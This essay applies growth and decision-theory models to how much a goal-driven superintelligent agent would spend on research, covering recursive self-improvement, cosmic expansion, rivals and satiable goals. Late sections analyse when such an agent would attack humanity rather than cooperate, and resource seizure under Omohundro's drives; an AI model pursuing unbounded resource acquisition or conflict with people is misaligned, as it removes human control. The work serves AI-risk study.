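Suppose the agent's resources grow by 2 percent a year and b is 2. Productivity then grows by 1 percent a year and output by 3 percent. At a discount rate of 13 percent, the best research share is 8 percent. It rises to 14 percent at a discount rate of 7 percent, to 25 percent at 4 percent and to 32 percent at 3.1 percent. As the discount rate falls towards the growth rate of output, the share approaches 1/(1 + b), which is one third.

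Patience therefore raises the research share in this model, but only up to a limit that depends on b. The limit matches the result for β = 0.5, because constant research effort in Jones's model makes productivity grow in proportion to t^(1/b). If researchers duplicate each other's work, doubling their number less than doubles the rate of discovery, and the limit is lower.

The best research share stays constant only while the agent's resources keep growing. If they stop growing, productivity growth slows towards zero, and the best research share also falls towards zero if the agent discounts the future.

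### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The value of b is an empirical question. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the product of the effective number of researchers and their research productivity. Across industries, products and firms, they find that research effort is rising substantially while research productivity is falling sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components that fit on a computer chip. Maintaining that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so the number required has doubled roughly every ten or eleven years.

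A far-sighted agent can keep spending a large share of its time on research even when each additional year of study raises output by a smaller percentage than the year before. When A = tᵝ, for example, the percentage gains shrink in this way, but the agent still spends a constant share of its time on study. That share depends on β, the number of times output doubles for each doubling of research.

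If chip density doubles every two years, it has doubled more than twenty times while research effort doubled about four times, so β is about 5 for computer chips. An agent whose output rose in proportion to chip density should spend more than 80 percent of its time on research, despite the eighteenfold increase in researchers. Few goals depend that closely on chips, and β is lower for the economy as a whole. Research employment rose sixfold over four decades, or about 4.5 percent a year. With productivity growth of 2 percent a year, β is about 0.45, which corresponds to a research share of 31 percent.

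These estimates are rough because research has spillovers and long delays, and productivity also grows for other reasons. They also cover only sixfold and eighteenfold increases in effort. An agent that studied for a third of a million years would do ten thousand times as much research as one that studied for a third of a century. We cannot tell from the data whether β would stay the same over such a range.

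In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy reviews the evidence and finds considerable agreement about what the data show. The intense debate is largely about what to call an idea. Fort and colleagues argue that Bloom and colleagues infer a shortage of ideas from slow growth without measuring the ideas. Fort's team uses US census records for 1977 to 2021 to count patents separately from growth. Patents per dollar of research spending fell among publicly traded companies but rose across all firms. A firm that doubled its research spending could expect about 20 percent more patents in the late 1970s and about 39 percent more by the 2010s.

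Fort and colleagues also find that a firm's patents predict its growth in output per worker about as well as they used to, or better. The slowdown appears in other factors that affect all firms. They suggest that firms may be gaining less from one another's ideas, and they mention regulation and market structure among other influences on growth. The explanation matters because regulation and competition would not hold back an agent that controlled everything, but a real shortage of useful discoveries would. Patents are an imperfect measure of such discoveries, and Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patented ideas might be getting easier to find while more important, unpatented ones get harder to find.

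### Research that improves the researcher

In the models above, research improves production but not the researcher. Omohundro expected agents to study their own design, which may also make them better at research. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) identifies the key unknown as the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much more intelligent an agent becomes by using its intelligence to improve itself.

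Yudkowsky sets out three positions. On the first, returns are logarithmic, so w units of mental work produce an improvement of log(w). Reinvesting that gives log(w + log(w)), which is hardly more, and the process soon levels off. On the second, improvements continue at a roughly exponential rate, as economic growth has. On the third, each round of improvement gains enough to make the next round faster. He supports the third by pointing out that human brains evolved without requiring exponentially more evolutionary effort for each advance. Humans have also never been able to reinvest the gains from their discoveries in larger or faster brains.

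In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) extend Jones's model to include this feedback, in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable and more capable systems help find better algorithms. In their model, without any growth in human labour or computing power, algorithmic progress speeds up only if a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1 percent, counting all the effects of the first improvement. At exactly 1 percent, growth is exponential. Below that, percentage growth slows unless outside inputs keep increasing.

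Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Between early 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Engineers at the company reported that a related model made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very probably an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9 percent per point. They conclude that the feedback has so far been too weak to sustain acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

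Even feedback below the threshold can greatly increase the best research share. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which suggests a β of about 1 and a research share of 50 percent. β would rise to more than 2 and the share to about 70 percent if AI research also became 9 percent more productive with each point. This calculation assumes that output is proportional to algorithmic efficiency, that researchers don't duplicate each other's work and that returns stay constant. Above the threshold, a sufficiently patient agent would put almost everything into research for as long as the acceleration lasted.

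Cunningham and colleagues give several reasons why rapid progress might not last long. AI may speed up only some parts of research, and the rest would then hold back overall progress. Computing power or data may run short. Some algorithms are already close to a natural limit. If a program uses half a chip's capacity, for example, improvements can at most double its speed. They expect such limits to produce growth spurts, periods of rapid progress that end when one kind of improvement runs out.

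In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the effect of more capable models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the chain. They find no overwhelming evidence for any one bottleneck and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. An acceleration would still not show that an agent had reason to do research for ever. There might be a limit to what the agent could discover, which it would just reach sooner.

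### Technological maturity

Bostrom uses "technological maturity" for a state in which an agent's control over nature is close to the physical maximum. Once an agent reaches it, further research can add little to its output. The argument for expecting research to reach such a point starts from physical limits. A kilogram of steel cannot make more than a thousand one-gram paperclips, so a factory that already turns 90 percent of its steel into paperclips can get at most 11 percent more from each kilogram.

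Arithmetic supports the same conclusion for growth in general. If output grew by 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10⁸⁶, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Long before then, growth would have to slow, or each atom would have to become worth more than today's entire economy. The economist Robin Hanson has also argued that important new discoveries will probably be rare for our distant descendants. If so, the curve with a ceiling is the right one in the long run, and an agent that looks far enough ahead spends almost none of its time on research.

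One objection is that nobody knows how far away the ceiling is. In the study-then-produce model, the agent with a million years studied for only 115 years because k was 0.1, a learning rate that takes it 63 percent of the way to the ceiling in ten years. The table shows the results for slower rates.

| Study needed to get 63% of the way to the ceiling | Best study time out of a million years |
|---|---|
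| 10 years | 115 years (0.01%) |
| 1,000 years | 6,900 years (0.7%) |
| 100,000 years | 218,000 years (22%) |
| 10 million years | 494,000 years (49%) |

Every row has a ceiling, and the agent has the same goal and horizon throughout, yet the best research share varies from almost nothing to nearly half. So we can infer little about an agent with a finite horizon from the claim alone that discovery must end eventually. Someone who expects a small research share must also claim that discovery will end early in the agent's future. This is quite plausible for an agent that learns quickly and plans for billions of years, but much less certain for one that plans for a few centuries.

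Physical limits are also easier to identify for some parts of a task than for others. We can calculate how many paperclips a kilogram of steel can make, but it is harder to say how much of the universe an agent could reach, or whether some unknown process could turn other matter into steel. The possibility of new physics makes the limits even harder to identify.

The agent can start without knowing where the ceiling is. It can watch how quickly its methods improve and apply the same stopping rule as before. But slow progress does not prove that little remains to be found. If discoveries come in spurts, a large advance may follow a thousand years without progress. An agent that suspects this can move most of its resources into production and keep a small research programme going. Devoting 0.1 percent of its resources to research for a million years would add up to a thousand years of full-time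 study.

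## Learning before expanding, with and without rivals

An agent that studies before it produces loses whatever becomes unavailable while it studies. If it wants paperclips in every galaxy it can reach, it loses galaxies, because the accelerating expansion of space carries distant ones out of any ship's reach. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a ship leaving now at almost the speed of light could eventually reach any of about 20 billion galaxies, the farthest 16.5 billion light years away. About three of these become unreachable every year.

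A year's delay loses thousands of stars every second, but only about one part in 5 billion of the total. Waiting a million years loses about 0.02 percent of the galaxies, and a billion years about 20 percent. The share matters more than the number because a better method improves what the agent does in every galaxy it reaches. Ord concludes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the speed of the ships, the chance of success or the quality of the result by one part in 5 billion. For speed, one part in 15 billion is enough, because the volume within reach grows with the cube of speed.

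Bostrom (2003) had earlier made a similar comparison for humanity in *Astronomical Waste*. He estimates that each second of delay in colonizing our local supercluster of galaxies loses about 10²⁹ potential human lives, if computers can run human minds. He still argues that reducing the risk of never colonizing space matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while we could realistically change the date of colonization only by years or decades. Lowering that risk by one percentage point, he argues, is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At Ord's rate of loss, the same reduction is worth a delay of about 50 million years, or more if colonization was unlikely to begin with, since one point is then a larger proportional gain.

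Bostrom's argument concerns human survival and the value of human lives, so applying it to a paperclip maximizer extends it. It carries over fairly well to a linear goal, one whose value rises in proportion to the resources devoted to it, provided the agent does not discount the future and can improve its prospects by waiting. Bostrom states similar conditions for his own argument, though he allows some departure from them. He also says the conclusion changes for people who care only about those already alive. They must balance safety against speed, because the living have to survive long enough to benefit. If one person in forty died each year, each year of delay would destroy 2.5 percent of the value, more than a hundred million times Ord's rate.

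### When to stop studying

We can add these losses to the earlier rule for an agent that studies first and produces later. Let A(t) be how much the agent can make of each galaxy after t years of study. Waiting reduces the value of the whole endowment each year by three fractions, which are the discount rate r, the chance h that a rival takes everything, and the share l of galaxies that move out of reach. If the agent launches after t years, its expected value is proportional to

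A(t) × e^(−(r + h + l)t).

Another year of study raises the first factor by the fraction A′(t)/A(t) and lowers the second by r + h + l. The agent should therefore keep studying as long as

A′(t)/A(t) > r + h + l.

The table sets r to zero and l to Ord's figure of one in 5 billion, and uses three of the earlier curves for the returns to study.

| Yearly chance that a rival takes everything | A = √t | A = ln t | A = 1 − e^(−t/10) |
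|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 billion years | 258 million years | 200 years |
| 1 in a million | 500,000 years | 88,000 years | 115 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 years | 1,400 years | 69 years |
| 1 in 100 | 50 years | 30 years | 24 years |

Without rivals, the best study time depends almost entirely on the returns to research. The agent in the last column soon approaches the ceiling and loses only about 600 galaxies while it studies. The agent in the first column gives up 39 percent of the galaxies it could have reached, but gets about 7,000 times as much from each remaining galaxy as it would have after 50 years of study. This is worthwhile only if returns follow the same curve while total study grows by a factor of 50 million, far beyond the range of the economic evidence.

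Treating l as constant is accurate enough here, because it implies that the agent loses 18 percent of the galaxies in a billion years and 86 percent in 10 billion, close to Ord's figures of about 20 and 80 percent. His figures depend on the standard model of cosmology. If the expansion of space is not accelerating, delay need not put any galaxy permanently out of reach. If dark energy is stronger than the model assumes, expansion could tear all matter apart at a particular date, which would give the agent a deadline. Ord says current measurements fit the standard model but do not yet exclude these alternatives.

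Even a slight danger from rivals matters more than the expansion of space. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of losing to a rival is 5,000 times Ord's rate of loss, so an agent would have to be extremely confident of its safety before it could ignore rivals. Slight impatience also matters more than expansion, since a discount rate of 0.001 percent is 50,000 times Ord's rate. But h should include only the danger that launching would remove. If a rival could take the galaxies just as easily after the agent had settled them, that rival gives the agent no reason to hurry.

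A lasting danger of 1 percent a year also differs from uncertainty about whether any rival exists. Suppose the agent is equally likely to have no rival or to have one with a 1 percent chance of taking everything each year. On the curve with a ceiling, the agent should study for 32 years, slightly longer than if it were sure of the rival. On the curve A = √t, it should still study for about 2.5 billion years, because the chance of becoming thousands of times more productive outweighs the even chance that a rival exists and will almost certainly take everything. An agent that valued its first galaxy far more than its billionth would probably refuse this gamble.

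### Expanding first and studying later

The rule assumes that the agent must finish studying before it expands, but it may be able to do both at once. It could launch probes immediately, with instructions to occupy galaxies but leave their matter alone, and continue its research at home. When it found the best way to make paperclips, it would send the method to the probes by radio. It would then need to do very little study before the launch.

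The timescales make this plan look practical. Ord calculates that even at the speed of light, reaching half of the accessible galaxies takes 30 billion years and reaching 90 percent takes 60 billion. Signals also travel faster than probes. If the probes move at half the speed of light, they can never get beyond half the maximum radius, and by Ord's figures the home galaxy could keep sending useful findings to all of them for more than 10 billion years after launch. If the probes travel at almost the speed of light, findings sent after 2.5 billion years still reach about 61 percent of the galaxies. An agent that delayed its launch until then could reach only the same 61 percent. By launching first, the agent also occupies the other 39 percent, where its colonies can do their own research.

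The colonies would have plenty of time. After about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have cut off each group of galaxies from all the others, and Ord points out that each outpost could then pursue its goals patiently for trillions of years. The agent would not necessarily waste much fuel either. Stars turn less than 0.1 percent of their mass into starlight, so an agent that could extract energy from matter more efficiently, for example by dropping it into black holes, would still have nearly all of the fuel left.

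For some goals, waiting even increases what the agent can eventually do. The energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to the temperature, and in 500 billion years the background temperature of space will be about a trillionth of its current value. An agent that wanted to compute as much as possible might therefore claim galaxies early but wait to use them. Ord treats the trillionfold gain as an upper bound, since hardware may not work at such low temperatures, and notes that other researchers have questioned the strategy. A paperclip maximizer would gain much less, because lower temperatures don't increase the number of paperclips it can make from its steel.

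An agent that can expand first has much less reason to study for long before launch, because it needs to know something beforehand only if it could not correct a mistake afterwards. Likewise, with the two production methods, an agent that could switch back had little reason to run a study first. Expanding first does not reduce the total amount of research worth doing, and may even increase it, because the agent then has more resources to study with.

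If research raised a probe's top speed from 10 to 11 percent of the speed of light, it would bring a third more galaxies within reach. The stopping rule alone would justify waiting about 1.4 billion years for that gain. But the agent could launch the slower probes at once and send the faster ones when they were ready. The faster probes would overtake the slower ones, so the agent would lose only the resources used for the first wave.

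A flaw in a probe's goals is much harder to correct, because the probe's copies inherit it and may ignore any later request to stop. Ord mentions the related danger that a civilization's values may drift until it no longer pursues its original aims. He says it would need to set its outposts off in a good direction before they became isolated.

Suppose that after t years of testing, the chance that a probe still has a flaw that ruins everything is 1/t. An agent without rivals should test for about 71,000 years, leaving a 1 in 71,000 chance of disaster. Human engineers would not accept so long a test, but 71,000 years is a very small part of 2.5 billion years. If a rival poses a 1 percent danger each year, the agent should launch after ten and a half years, when the chance of a ruinous flaw is still almost 10 percent.

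An agent might also expand in order to learn. In an example of Bostrom's, a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet gathers resources from across the cosmos, partly to build computers that calculate better ways of using the planet. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, shows that this is worthwhile only up to a certain distance, because a colony can help only if its results can get home. By the time a probe reaches a very distant galaxy, the expansion of space prevents any signal from returning. If probes travel at almost the speed of light, signals from seven eighths of the volume they eventually settle can never reach home. At 26 percent of the speed of light, this falls to half. Olson infers that Bostrom's superintelligence would stop expanding where signals could no longer return.

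Nearer colonies can exchange many messages with the home galaxy. Olson calculates how many the two could send, one after another, before expansion separates them. The number is about 2,770 for NGC 300, a galaxy about 6 million light years away, and about 70 for the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away. An agent spread over billions of light years could therefore share its discoveries widely, but most of its colonies could never ask home about a problem and receive an answer.

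### Learning about rivals

A rival leaves an agent less time to gain scientific knowledge, which is knowledge of how the world works and of techniques that can be reused at any scale. But the rival also gives the agent more reason to gain strategic knowledge, which is knowledge of what other agents can do, want and will do.

In the earlier example, the agent was equally unsure whether it had no rival or one with a 1 percent yearly chance of taking everything. If it could find out at the start, it would study for 24 years with a rival and 200 without one, instead of 32 in either case. On the curve with a ceiling, knowing would raise its expected total by 3.6 percent, equivalent to 600 million more galaxies. On the curve A = √t, knowing would add only about 0.01 percent, because an uninformed agent would plan as if it had no rival anyway, and one that knew it had a rival would gain little in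 the few decades before the rival struck. These figures count only the gain from choosing a better launch date. An agent that could stop the rival or reach an agreement with it might gain much more.

Such knowledge may be hard to get. Ord explains that a civilization expanding at half the speed of light would be halfway to an observer when its first light arrived. Ignoring the expansion of space, if it started a billion light years away, the observer would have about a billion years of warning. At 90 percent of the speed of light the warning would be about 110 million years, and at 99 percent about 10 million. A civilization could also hide by delaying visible activity in a galaxy until light from that activity could no longer escape the region it planned to settle. Seeing no other civilizations is therefore only weak evidence that no fast-moving rival exists.

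Strategic knowledge also tends to go out of date. A rival can move its ships or change its plans, possibly because it has noticed that someone is watching. An agent with rivals may therefore have to keep gathering knowledge that a singleton, which has no significant rival, would never need.

### Private gains without any common gain

Research on rivals can benefit one agent without producing anything. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) distinguishes foreknowledge, which means learning early what everyone will eventually learn, such as next year's weather, from discovery, which means learning something that would stay unknown unless someone investigated, such as the properties of a material.

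In his main example, everyone has the same amount of corn and the same beliefs. Next year each person will have 200 units of corn in state *a*, which has a 60 percent probability, and 80 in state *b*. People can trade claims that pay one unit of corn in only one state. A claim for state *a* sells for 0.3 units of present corn, and a claim for state *b* sells for 0.5.

Suppose one person secretly learns that state *a* will occur. He sells his claims to 80 units in state *b*, which he knows will be worthless, for 40 units of present corn. He uses that corn to buy claims to about 133 more units in state *a*, so he ends up with 333 instead of 200. He would also gain if he secretly learned that state *b* would occur, ending up with 200 units instead of 80. But if everyone learns which state will occur, prices change at once and nobody can make a profitable trade. Each person ends up with what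 he would have had anyway, so the community should pay nothing for the information.

Production changes this result only partly. Hirshleifer next lets each person give up one unit of present corn to grow either 25 units in state *a* or 24 in state *b*. At the original prices, a crop for state *b* is worth more, so everybody plants it. If everyone learned that state *a* was coming, they would all switch to the crop for state *a*, and the information would benefit the community. Someone who learns it secretly still plants for state *b*, even though that crop will yield no corn, because he can sell the worthless claims to it at the old price for a large profit.

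Arrow had argued that firms do too little research because others can copy their discoveries. Hirshleifer identifies an opposing incentive, which can lead people to spend heavily on information that only transfers wealth between them. The same can happen between agents with vast holdings. Suppose two of them compete for 100 galaxies, and each wins a share equal to its share of their combined spending on intelligence about the other. Each does best by spending resources worth 25 galaxies if the other does the same. Each then wins 50 galaxies, as it would have if neither had spent anything, but together they have spent resources worth half the prize. A single agent that owned all 100 would spend nothing on such intelligence. Rivalry can therefore increase the share of resources spent on research even when it cuts scientific study short.

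An agent may also lose when its rivals know that it has information. Suppose it wants to sell a star system whose value to it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the system is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer. If neither has surveyed the system, both can expect to gain from a sale at any price between 50 and 75. Now suppose the buyer knows that the seller has surveyed it. If the buyer offers 60, the seller will accept only when the system is worth less than 60 to it, or 30 on average. The system would then be worth an average of 45 to the buyer, who expects to lose 15. The buyer would expect to lose on any other offer too, so there is no sale.

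The seller would have done better without the survey, or with a survey that nobody knew about. Bostrom's warning about agents that can observe each other's minds applies here, and it matters for artificial agents that can inspect one another's code. Such an agent might even give up resources to prove that it has not looked at something. To prove this, the seller in the example would give up as much as it expected to gain from the sale.

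### Races for territory

When nobody can enforce a claim to an empty galaxy, the agents who get there first keep it. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models colonists who land at an "oasis" such as a star, grow there for a while, and then launch seeds towards other oases. Their preferences vary, but over many generations the frontier comes to consist of those who travel at the highest speed they can sustain, even if colonists in general don't want to go fast. Colonists who stop for longer than this strategy allows fall behind.

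Colonists in the race use up nearly everything they gain. At the leading edge, only one of the seeds a colony launches survives, on average, to found another colony. Seeds that can withstand the journey are therefore extremely valuable. In Hanson's example, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth as much as a million that are twice as penetrating, or a thousand that are four times as penetrating, because halving the danger per light year raises a one in a trillion chance of surviving the trip to one in a million. Frontier colonists would have strong reason to study shielding and to find out which oases are still empty, since a seed in the model cannot try again if it lands somewhere already occupied.

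Hanson's model assumes that technology no longer changes, which he considers plausible once the laws of physics are well known and people have explored a very wide range of designs. His colonists have already done their research or inherited it, so the model does not show that competition puts an end to science.

Even so, Hanson finds two cases in which colonists should launch no seeds until growth at home has begun to slow. He infers that colonists with the preferences that selection favours would stay in our solar system until economic growth, which has historically sped up, started to slow down. The reasoning is similar to that behind the stopping rule, since a fast-growing colony gains more seeds by waiting than it loses by starting late. If research were keeping growth high, these colonists would have reason to continue it before leaving, despite the competition.

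The strength of selection depends on the number of generations. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) observes that Hanson's settlers make short hops, so selection has many generations to act. In a model where probes instead cross great distances directly, there are few generations and the launches use limited resources, so competition within the expanding civilization might lead to different strategies. After proposing his model, Hanson (2008) wrote that our descendants' behaviour at the frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate.

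Complete coordination would produce what Bostrom calls a singleton, which has no rivals to outrun or beat in an arms race. It could skip the intelligence work that used up half the prize for the two competing agents, and test its probes for 71,000 years instead of ten. But it might not remain a singleton after expanding. Its colonies would be too far apart to correct one another's mistakes, and if their goals drifted, it would have created rivals that already held most of its territory. How to keep distant copies loyal is a strategic question that a singleton has to answer before launch.

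## Which goals need little knowledge

A paperclip maximizer values a paperclip equally wherever and whenever it is made, so a discovery can stay useful to it for billions of years and in billions of galaxies. Other goals end sooner, cover less space or need less. Bostrom thinks almost any goal gives a singleton reason to acquire resources. Whether almost any goal also demands knowledge depends on how many goals are exceptions and how little knowledge each exception needs.

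### Goals with a deadline or a fixed place

An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible by midnight can use a discovery only until midnight. Suppose two hours remain and production must stop while the agent studies. A one-hour study is worthwhile only if it more than doubles the rate of production, and a 110-minute study must raise the rate more than twelvefold. These figures are the same for any number of factories if all of them must stop. But if one factory can experiment while a thousand others carry on, even a small improvement may be worth finding. A deadline therefore rules out long projects more reliably than research in general.

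A deadline makes little difference to the research share when the goal is itself a discovery. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recall a speculation by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, might consume the Earth to build computers. A machine that had to finish the proof by Friday would have no time for that, but it would still spend the whole week on research.

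An agent that cares about only one planet has fewer uses for what it learns. If each of the 20 billion galaxies within reach has 100 billion planets, the agent's stakes are about 2 × 10²¹ times smaller than if it cared about all of them. By the earlier formulas, it needs only a few hundred fewer measurements to choose between two methods, but only about 1/45-billionth as many to set a furnace temperature.

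Bostrom replies that even an agent whose goals concern only its home planet could want distant matter, to build defences around the planet and computers that improve its plans. He expects the agent to keep doing this even if the returns fall steeply, because expanding further takes so few resources.

The value of better plans depends on how good the present plan is. If it already achieves 99 percent of what the best possible plan would, no amount of computing could add more than about 1 percent, so the agent should give up no more than that to get it. If the plan is within one part in a billion of the best, the limit is a billionth. A billionth of a planet with the Earth's mass is still about 6 trillion tonnes, which should be enough to build many probes.

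Bostrom's reply is therefore strong for an agent that already knows how to build probes. But suppose developing them would take 1 percent of the planet's output for a thousand years, or ten years' output in all. If the agent cares equally about each of the next billion years, that is one part in 100 million of what it could produce in that time. The project is worthwhile for a 1 percent improvement, but not for an improvement of one part in a billion. Defences might justify the project even when better plans do not, because removing a one-in-a-thousand danger of losing the planet is worth a thousandth of everything the agent cares about.

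### Goals that a limited amount satisfies

A satiable goal is one that a limited amount of resources satisfies fully or almost fully. Suppose an agent with resources R gets a value of

u = 1 − e^(−R/R₀),

where R₀ sets the scale of its needs. The value can approach 1 but never reach it. The last column of the table gives the largest share of its resources that the agent should spend on a research project with an even chance of doubling what it gets from the rest. For a linear goal, that share is 33 percent in every row.

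| Resources | Value reached | Value added by doubling resources | Largest share worth spending on the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1R₀ | 0.095 | 0.086 | 33% |
| R₀ | 0.632 | 0.233 | 29% |
| 10R₀ | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 6.9% |
| 1,000R₀ | almost exactly 1 | practically nothing | 0.07% |

With few resources, the satiable agent behaves like a linear one. Once it owns 10R₀ or more, the most it would spend on the project stays at about 0.69R₀, so the share of its resources it would spend falls towards zero as it owns more.

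If research is certain to double the yield, the satiable agent would give up almost half of its resources for it at any level of wealth, just as a linear agent would. It still prefers more to less, and the exchange leaves it with slightly more. A satiable goal therefore reduces the demand for research only if the research is risky or the agent has another use for the resources. At 10R₀, for example, the satiable agent should refuse a discovery that doubles its yield if the experiment has more than about a 1 in 22,000 chance of ruining everything, while a linear agent would accept a risk of up to one half.

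Perhaps few agents have only satiable goals. *Instrumental Convergence*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, describes a hypothetical superintelligence that cares about anywhere from a hundred to ten million strange things, and argues that more resources would help with any that are open-ended. If each preference independently has a 1 percent chance of being open-ended, an agent with 100 preferences has a 63 percent chance of at least one open-ended preference, and an agent with 1,000 almost certainly has one.

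Even one open-ended preference with very little weight can control what a wealthy agent does. Suppose the agent adds 0.000001 × R/R₀ to the value above. Once it has more than about 14R₀, each further unit of resources adds more value through this small preference than through the large one. With a billion times R₀, it would again spend about a third of its resources on an even chance of doubling its yield. The exemption for satiable goals therefore holds only if all of the agent's preferences are satiable or its resources are modest.

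### Checking 32 paperclips

A limited goal can also keep an agent busy even if the agent has no other preferences. In another of Bostrom's examples, an agent wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it checks that they meet the specification, checks again, and keeps acquiring resources for more checks.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that its paperclips are faulty, and that each check finds nine in ten faults, which it can then repair. The first check raises its chance of success by 0.0000009 and the second by 0.00000009. However many checks it runs, they would add no more than one millionth in total. If each check also had a one in ten billion chance of damaging a paperclip beyond repair, the agent should stop after four, because a fifth would remove a risk of 9 in 100 billion but add a risk of 10 in 100 billion.

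Bostrom therefore requires that further checks use up nothing the agent values and that no other action has a higher expected utility. An agent that values only its 32 paperclips may well meet these conditions, since it has no other use for time or matter. It could spend almost all its resources on checking and gain almost nothing. A large share of resources spent on research therefore doesn't show that the goal needs much knowledge. A slight preference for saving energy would stop the checks if the agent valued the energy for one more check at more than a millionth of the value it places on success.

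The calculation also assumes that checks fail independently. If they all rely on the same faulty ruler, repeating them doesn't help, and the agent must find a better way to measure or ask whether it has understood what counts as a paperclip. Removing the last part of the doubt may therefore require more science than removing the first, but it is still worth at most a millionth.

### Inaction, ignorance and known methods

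The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives using as few resources as possible as an example of a goal that limits an agent's growth. Learning uses energy, so an agent with this goal should learn something only if doing so will save more energy than it uses. It might use 100 units of energy to learn how to run on 5 units a year instead of 10. But if it can switch itself off, it only needs to know how to do that.

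Leaving the world alone can mean several things, some of which demand a lot of knowledge. An agent that wants only to avoid acting needs to know almost nothing. If it wants a forest to stay exactly as it is, it may have to study pests, fires, climate and asteroids. If it wants the future to unfold as though it had never existed, it has to predict the side effects of everything it does, including taking measurements, so doing nothing may be better than investigating.

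Even a goal that includes ignorance may rule out very little research. An agent that wants never to learn how a novel ends can study everything else, and has some reason to find out which books discuss the ending so it can avoid them. LessWrong Wiki also mentions the goal of being as unintelligent as possible, which rules out much more learning. Bostrom remarks that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

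Research is also worth nothing to an agent that already knows the best way to reach its goal. It is easy to imagine this of Bostrom's agent that wants to count the grains of sand on Boracay, because counting is a familiar method and the amount of sand is finite. His agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi forever may know an excellent formula, but a faster computer would still give it more digits, so it has reason to study electronics and physics. For research to be worthless to an agent with an open-ended goal, the agent must already know the best way to obtain and use resources as well as the best way to do the task.

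### Caution and wealth

Goals cannot be sorted by a general rule that cautious agents want more knowledge, or that rich agents want more than poor ones. Hilton (1981), in *The Determinants of Information Value*, brought together general results showing that some features of an information source affect its value in a consistent direction, but features of the decision and of the person deciding do not. Lawrence, in *Attitude towards risk, prospect variability, and the value of imperfect information*, likewise states that the value of information has no general monotonic relation to risk aversion or initial wealth, so it need not consistently rise or fall as either increases.

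This is because an agent indifferent to risk cares only about how information changes its average result, while a cautious agent also cares about how widely its results vary. Suppose an agent can accept or decline each of two projects. The first is equally likely to gain 6 or lose 2, and the second is equally likely to gain 2 or lose 6. The table shows the most that each agent would pay to learn a project's outcome before deciding. All agents but the first have the satiable utility function above, and a smaller R₀ makes an agent more cautious.

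| Agent | Information about the first project | Information about the second project |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to risk | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| R₀ = 10 | 1.34 | 0.95 |
| R₀ = 3.3 | 1.78 | 0.85 |
| R₀ = 1 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Without information, the first three agents accept the first project. Information protects them from its loss, and more cautious agents pay more for this protection. The most cautious agent would decline the project without information, so information offers it only a chance of gain, which it values less. No agent accepts the second project without information, and the amount agents pay for information about it falls steadily as caution increases.

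*Effects of Risk Aversion on the Value of Information* shows that if two agents would both accept an investment uninformed, the more cautious one values perfect information more, though this need not hold for partial information. *The Effect of Risk Aversion on the Expected Value of Perfect Information* shows that, for a class of unfavourable projects, a risk-neutral agent values perfect information at least as much as a cautious one. In the investment models that Kihlstrom (2022) surveys in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Information for Investors*, more cautious investors value information less.

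Wealth has no consistent effect either. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth would pay 1.39 for information about the first project when its wealth is 2 and 1.76 when it is 3, but only 1.30 when it is 10 and 1.03 when it is 100. So an agent with a satiable goal may have little use for knowledge that would only bring it more resources, but it can still pay a lot for knowledge that protects what it has.

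Caution can also make an agent with Omohundro's drives less likely to fight over resources. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010), Shulman argues that the drives are less threatening when an AI has a plausible but uncertain chance of defeating humanity, because such an AI is less likely to succeed and has less reason to choose conflict over cooperation. He suggests that building systems whose resource demands are easy to satisfy could reduce the risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* similarly proposes training AI systems to value additional resources less the more they have, so that a small offer could persuade them to cooperate.

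Suppose humanity offers the satiable agent 10R₀ for cooperating. If the agent would get nothing by losing, it should attack only if its chance of winning is above 99.995 percent. A linear agent that could win a million times the offer should attack if its chance is above one in a million. If both agents start with a 50 percent chance, learning how to raise it to 51 percent is worth 10,000 times the offer to the linear agent but nothing to the satiable agent, which would still cooperate. Discounting also favours cooperation if the rewards of victory would come late.

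### What the formal models assume

In the formal model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, the universe consists of separate regions. The resources an agent assigns to a region determine what it can do there, including whether it can obtain more resources.

Their main theorem concerns a region to which the agent is indifferent. Suppose the agent can extract at least as many resources from this region as it uses in doing so, and that with those resources it could achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them. Every optimal strategy then extracts resources from the region. This is still true if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most the agent could lose in the region.

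In their example, the regions are strings of bits, and the agent wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about. Burning a bit gives it the energy to turn one zero into a one. It burns all the bits, or all but one, in the region it doesn't care about if the other regions contain enough zeros.

The theorem does not apply to an agent that already has everything it wants, or that wants every region left as it is, because more resources could not give it a better result. The theorem also assumes that the agent is completely patient. It values only the final state of the universe, so it loses nothing by waiting.

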